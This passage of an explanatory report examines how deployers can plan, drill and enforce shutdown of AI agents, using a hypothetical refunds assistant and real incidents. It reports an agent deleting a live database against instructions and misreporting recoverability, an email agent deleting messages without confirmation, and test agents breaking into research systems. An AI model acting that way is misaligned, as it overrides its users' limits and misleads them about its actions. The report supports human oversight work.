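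The study also suggests the law could require a delay before some actions become final, so that a stop has time to take effect. If the payment company held every refund above $100 for 30 minutes (illustrative figures), the manager could have cancelled the kettle refund after pressing stop. Customers would wait longer for their money, so the study would limit such delays to actions whose possible harm justifies the wait.

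## Why the shutdown path should be designed in advance

No law specifies the order in which the retailer should stop the refunds assistant's parts or who may restart it, so the retailer has to decide, either before the assistant goes live or after something goes wrong. Waiting has some appeal because planning takes staff time, the retailer may never need the plan, and the eventual failure may be one that nobody foresaw.

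### A proposal from 2023

The case for planning the shutdown path in advance goes back at least to 2023. That year, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed that users should always be able to start a "graceful shutdown". This could end one kind of action, such as spending money, or the agent's whole operation. The agent shouldn't be able to block or tamper with the shutdown.

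Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that someone stops while it is arranging a meeting for five people. It has sent two invitations, so two people now expect a meeting that may never happen. They suggest that the agent should prepare for this before it starts, perhaps by launching a script that will notify the invitees if the agent ends. The script would also help after a crash. But it is a carrier, since it acts after the agent has stopped, so it belongs on the deployer's inventory. Shavit and colleagues add that the fallback for a complicated task might need a second agent, which someone must also be able to stop.

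| Recommendation in 2023 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A user can stop the agent, or one kind of action, at any time | Common frameworks have stop commands, but none of the six that Khan tested stopped everything an operator would expect |
| The agent prepares a fallback before it acts | Some frameworks record completed steps, but deployers still have to write the notices and corrections |
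| Stopping an agent also stops its sub-agents | Researchers can calculate which agents should lose authority, but reaching all of them is still difficult |
| Both the deployer and the data centre can stop the agent | Deployers and model providers have switches, but few rules deal with the servers |
| Warning signs can trigger a stop automatically | Spending caps do this, and OpenAI is building automatic shutdown for severe problems |

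Lawmakers have also taken up the idea in the EU AI Act and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Shutdown switches have spread faster than prepared fallbacks, probably because a company can sell the same switch to many customers, while each deployer needs its own fallback.

### Five reasons to prepare

The argument for designing the path in advance combines five claims, some of which are stronger than others.

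One is that assistants act faster than people can confer. That depends on the assistant. The harm done while people talk is roughly

actions per hour × hours of delay × harm per action

If an assistant issues 20 refunds an hour of up to $200 each, a half-hour discussion about whether to shut it down could cost the retailer up to $2,000 (illustrative figures). Most retailers could afford that. An assistant emailing customers' addresses to strangers at 100 messages a minute would send 3,000 in the same half hour, and nobody could recall them. Speed is therefore a good reason to have automatic stops on fast or irreversible actions. It matters little in cases like New York City's chatbot, where officials had months to confer and needed a deadline more than a faster way to shut it down.

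Mapping an assistant's access and dependencies is also hard during an incident. An engineer can search for active keys in an afternoon, but will probably miss something, as Salesloft did when it first revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens and left its email tokens working. People who know about an unusual connection may be asleep or have left the company.

The claim that some controls must exist before deployment is the strongest, because it is almost a matter of logic. The retailer can't attach an idempotency key to a payment it has already sent, work out which emails went into a summary if nobody recorded them, or block the assistant without also blocking the manager if they share a login. An engineer can add the missing controls during an incident, but they will protect only later work.

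Someone must also have the authority to stop the assistant. If nobody has been given it before an incident, staff may have to phone a senior manager, who may not answer. Employees also have a reason to wait, because stopping the assistant causes a visible delay and may prove unnecessary. A written rule that lets anyone on duty pause the assistant, without blame for a false alarm, removes much of that reason.

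Finally, a stop that nobody has tested may not work. In Khan's framework tests, some ordinary commands failed even though their names suggested that they would work.

Four incidents show how well these claims match practice. All four became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often an improvised stop succeeds.

### Knight Capital's retired code

The best-documented case comes from stock trading. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, used an automatic router called SMARS to send customers' orders to the exchanges. On August 1, 2012, SMARS sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

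The cause was a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a large order into smaller ones and counted the shares bought or sold, so it would stop when the large order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

In July 2012, Knight set out to replace Power Peg with new code on its eight servers. The new code reused a flag, a setting in each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth read the flag, started Power Peg and kept sending orders.

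Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market, so its engineers looked for the fault while it kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made things worse because those servers still contained Power Peg and started running it too.

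Planning would have helped at two points. If Knight had deleted Power Peg when it stopped using it in 2003, the flag would have had nothing to start. The SEC also thinks a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. The retailer has the same problem whenever it stops using a tool but leaves its code and credentials in place.

Once the orders had started, a rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have prevented much of the loss. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. An automatic limit could have acted sooner. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales, so at the average pace it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. But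 the account also held shares from other sources, so a hard limit might sometimes have stopped legitimate trading.

The order also shows how long mapping can take. From July 2011, a new rule required Knight to keep a written description of its risk controls. The first version was incomplete, the next left out a major trading group, and a year later staff were still adding important systems. A company that needs more than a year to describe its controls in ordinary conditions can't expect to do it in 45 minutes.

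### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts at the time, the agent deleted the application's live database after he had told it to make no more changes. It also told him that the data could not be recovered, but he then recovered it.

Lemkin needed an agent that couldn't reach the live database while it was developing the application, and a restore procedure that he had already tried. A faster stop button would not have helped him, because a single action did the damage. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised similar changes, including separate databases for development and live use, and a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan but not change anything. The case supports the claim about controls before deployment.

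The incident also shows why nobody should rely on the agent to explain how to recover from its own mistake. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the records by hand.

### An inbox and a Mac mini

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. She used her phone to order it to stop, and when that failed, she ran to the computer hosting the agent and ended it there.

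The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. Compaction can remove an instruction that exists only in the conversation, but it can't change a permission set at the mail service. *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, puts the loss at hundreds of messages. Both accounts depend on what Yue posted.

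According to another user quoted by PC Gamer (2026), the word "stop" on its own would have ended the task. Yue had tried "do not do that" and several longer phrases. If so, the agent had a working stop command that Yue didn't know how to use in an emergency. She had run the agent on a small test inbox for weeks, and she said its success there had made her overconfident. Trying once to stop it from her phone during those weeks might have revealed the problem.

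A prepared shutdown path would therefore probably have saved most of the messages. A way to cut the agent's access at the mail service would have been better, since that doesn't depend on the agent understanding a command. She could also have withheld permission to delete until she trusted the agent with her real inbox.

### OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face but, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. Casar (2026), a member of Congress who had demanded OpenAI's logs, said about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

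OpenAI had earlier chances to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on June 27 led staff to suspicious activity, but that the people on call decided the evaluation could continue. Evaluations also continued after another alert on July 5. The attack on Hugging Face began about a week later. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

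OpenAI answered Casar's questions on August 31 without supplying the logs. It told him and another House Democrat, Doris Matsui, that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*. People currently decide when to shut down a run, but OpenAI eventually aims for graduated responses, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

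Those rules might have prevented the breach. OpenAI had people on call and could stop its evaluations, but it lacked a default that favoured stopping and a firm condition for continuing. A brief pause in June wouldn't have been enough if staff had restarted the evaluations without understanding the cause. The stop also had to cover all of the hundreds of agents that were running.

The current procedure may still be too slow for the fastest failures. Fortune (2026) reports that the monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, an hour could pass before anyone paused the run, which is longer than Knight's entire 45-minute incident. This is a good reason to automate the response to severe alerts, if the alerts are accurate enough.

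OpenAI had published the white paper on interruptibility less than three years earlier. Although the paper was mainly about agents that companies deploy for users, its advice about automatic triggers would have applied equally well to these agents, which were in an internal test.

### A planned retirement and an emergency

The retailer needs two versions of its shutdown path, because the right order of steps depends on why it is stopping the assistant. In a planned retirement, the assistant finishes its work before it loses access. The times in this example are illustrative.

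| Time | Planned retirement |
|---|---|
| 30 days before | The owner notifies the payment company, names the employee who will take over complaints, and has an engineer update the list of credentials and carriers |
| One week before | Staff handle a full day's complaints by hand, and the engineer exports the assistant's instructions and test cases |
| Last day, 3:00 p.m. | New mail goes to staff, while the assistant finishes the complaints it has started |
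| 4:50 p.m. | The engineer disables the nightly job and the standby program |
| 5:00 p.m. | The tool gateway blocks new payments and emails, and requests already released get 30 seconds to finish |
| 5:01 p.m. | The engineer kills the harness and records that the stop was deliberate |
| 5:05 p.m. | The engineer stops the issue of new tokens, revokes the existing ones and disables the payment key |
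| 5:15 p.m. | A colleague checks each carrier and confirms that a $1 test refund fails |
| Next day | The retailer quarantines the memory and replaces every shared secret the assistant could read |
| Within 30 days | The retailer deletes or archives the memory and marks the identity as permanently retired |

Now suppose that someone has stolen the payment key.

| Time | Suspected compromise |
|---|---|
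| 2:10 p.m. | An alarm shows refunds going to a card that no customer has used |
| 2:12 p.m. | The engineer on duty has the payment company refuse the key, blocks the tool gateway and suspends the assistant's identity |
| 2:13 p.m. | The engineer revokes the mail tokens and ends all open sessions |
| 2:14 p.m. | The engineer disables the standby program and the nightly job, then kills the harness and its sub-agents |
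| 2:20 p.m. | Staff take over the mail, and a colleague copies the logs and quarantines the memory |
| 3:00 p.m. | The payments engineer compares unfinished refunds with the payment ledger |
| By 6:00 p.m. | The retailer replaces every secret the assistant could read |
| Following days | Investigators find out how the thief got the key, and only then does the retailer issue new credentials |

If the key were stolen, following the planned order would be expensive because the thief could bypass the retailer's gateway and send requests directly to the payment company. At one $200 refund a second, the five minutes between blocking the gateway and disabling the key would cost $60,000. Disabling the key first might leave three refunds with an unknown outcome, but even if staff paid all three twice, the retailer would lose only $600.

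Using the emergency order for an ordinary retirement would do the retailer less harm than the opposite mistake. It might interrupt eight refunds that take an employee ten minutes each to sort out, a total of 80 minutes, and often the total would be much less. The emergency order is therefore the better default for this assistant when the engineer on duty can't tell a fault from a theft, though it wouldn't be for an assistant that sorts patients' urgent messages.

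### The written plan

Operations teams call such a plan a runbook: instructions that someone can follow under pressure. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends writing one for every critical process that depends on an agent. Each should cover when to use it, the manual procedure, the credentials staff need, the main and backup contacts, the expected time, and when to return to automation.

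AWS mainly has in mind an agent that has failed and left work undone. The refunds assistant's plan must also cover an agent that works quickly and does the wrong thing. It could fit on two pages:

| Entry | In the refunds assistant's plan |
|---|---|
| When to stop | The thresholds on the monitoring list, or any suspicion of theft |
| Who may stop it | Anyone on duty in customer service, the payments engineer and the monitoring software |
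| How to stop it | The command for the tool gateway, the payment company's emergency number and the identifier of the key |
| What else could act | The list of credentials, sub-agents, queues, reservations and scheduled jobs |
| Who takes over | Two named employees and their deputies, with instructions for paying a refund by hand |
| Who may restart it | The owner and a second person, after they have checked the agreed conditions |
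| When the plan expires | Six months after the last full drill, or when the assistant gains a tool or credential |

Some of the example triggers in AWS's guidance, such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, would be too weak for an assistant that issues refunds. It could get 40% of them wrong all day without reaching that threshold. The threshold makes sense for deciding when an unreliable service has become useless, but an assistant that moves money needs a much lower one.

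AWS warns against keeping the plan in a system that depends on the agent. If the retailer stored the plan in its help-desk software and then had to suspend that software, nobody could read it. AWS recommends offline copies for the people on call. The retailer should also keep the plan out of the customer-service inbox, because the assistant and anyone who steals its mail token can read messages there.

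The plan should also be usable by someone who has never seen the assistant's code. According to AWS, a common weakness is having procedures that only one or two people understand. The retailer can test the plan by giving it to an employee from another team and watching where they get stuck.

### Drills and what to measure

AWS recommends that staff talk through the steps in a tabletop exercise every quarter and carry them out in a full drill, away from live operations, every six months. Tabletop exercises are easy to run and can reveal a wrong telephone number, but not a worker thread that keeps paying refunds after the screen shows "cancelled". AWS gives no measurements of how much either kind of exercise helps, so the intervals are a starting point.

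For a full drill, the retailer could connect a copy of the assistant to a test payment account and a test mailbox, and feed it invented complaints. An engineer would trigger an alarm while several refunds are in progress, without telling the employee on duty beforehand. The employee would follow the plan while a colleague records the times.

| Measure | From | To | March drill | September drill |
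|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | The alarm | The stop command | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time to last side effect | The stop command | The last payment or email outside the assistant | 4 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Time to full revocation | The decision to withdraw access | The moment every old credential fails when someone tries it | 55 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to fallback | The stop command | A person's first reply to a waiting customer | 2 hours | 20 minutes |
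| Unresolved actions | – | Refunds with an unknown outcome after one hour | 3 | 0 |

In these made-up results, the payment key failed within two minutes of the decision in March. Full revocation still took 55 minutes, because the mail service kept accepting an access token until it expired. The slowest credential determines the result:

time to full revocation = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times that the assistant's n credentials take to stop working. An average would have hidden how long the mail token took. Before September, the retailer shortened that token's lifetime to five minutes.

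The time to last side effect is provisional until each reservation and scheduled task from the drill has ended, or the retailer has confirmed that a fence would reject it.

Two successful drills a year are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. Even if it works in ten independent full drills, which would take five years, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The retailer can add a small automatic test every week that starts one test refund, stops it and checks the ledger. After a year of 52 successes, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to about 6%, but only for the part of the shutdown process that the test covers, and only if the assistant hasn't changed much in that time.

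Drills can also do damage. In October 2011, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, and one trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed the immediate problem, partly by adding a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders. At the end of the retailer's drill, someone should therefore confirm that the test accounts, test data and temporary permissions are gone, and check whether any fault found in the drill could affect other assistants.

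### Objections to shutdown controls

Plans go out of date, and an outdated plan can be worse than none. If an engineer replaced the payment key last month, an employee who follows the old instructions will disable a key that no longer works and wrongly believe that refunds have stopped. Frequent drills help only partly. If the assistant gains a tool every month and the retailer holds a full drill every six months, as many as six tools will not have been included in a drill by the time the next one starts.

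A better remedy is to update the plan as part of each change. The retailer could refuse to issue the assistant a new credential until someone has recorded how to revoke it, and every night software could compare the inventory with the credentials in use. These steps would keep the inventory current, but they wouldn't show whether the staff who are supposed to take over still know how to judge a complaint.

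A stop control also gives power to whoever can use it. Shavit and colleagues ask what restrictions would prevent people from using shutdowns to police harmless uses of agents. They would also like data centres to be able to stop a harmful agent. The operators would then need to know roughly what their customers' agents were doing, which threatens privacy. These concerns grow with the number of assistants the control can stop. If an angry employee pauses the refunds assistant, the retailer loses perhaps $300 an hour until someone notices, and it can identify the employee from the log. A government or cloud company that can stop thousands of businesses' assistants needs stricter limits, including an independent way to challenge the decision.

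The retailer can limit misuse by giving each assistant its own switch. One person should be enough to pause the refunds assistant, while a switch that stops every assistant in the company could require two. Waiting for a second approval slows the response to a real emergency, so a fault in one assistant should not require the company-wide switch. The retailer also has to weigh the cost of false alarms. An automatic trigger that wrongly pauses the assistant for an hour twice a month costs about $600 a month, which is easier to accept for a trigger on payments than for one on order look-ups.

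Stopping an AI assistant can itself do harm. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a faulty agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency. Preparation gives the operator better options than letting the agent continue or stopping it abruptly, but only if the deployer maintains the fallback. Shavit and colleagues also warn that people could lose the ability to shut agents down because nothing else can do the work, much as nobody could switch off the electricity grid without enormous harm. For example, a retailer that dismisses everyone who can handle refunds will be very reluctant to stop the assistant that handles them, even if the stop button still works.

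Shutting down a system also doesn't reverse what it has already done. When Knight's router stopped, the company still owned billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares, and its loss came from those positions. The retailer's plan therefore needs a budget and staff for corrections as well as instructions for stopping.

The objection about false confidence is the hardest to answer because people who have a stop button are often the least likely to doubt it. Before its losses, Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the new rule. The review confirmed that the existing controls worked as intended, but it didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certification after eight senior employees signed their own. According to the SEC, they all believed the company complied. A stop button could give the retailer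 similar confidence, and it might raise the assistant's refund limit from $200 to $1,000 because it can "always switch the assistant off".

The retailer can guard against this by making the assistant's authority depend on measured results. If the last drill took four minutes to stop all payments, payment limits should be low enough that the retailer can afford four minutes of wrong payments. If the drill is overdue, the refund limit could fall automatically from $200 to $50 until someone runs it. That would also give the customer-service manager, who wants the refunds queue to keep moving, a reason to schedule the drill.
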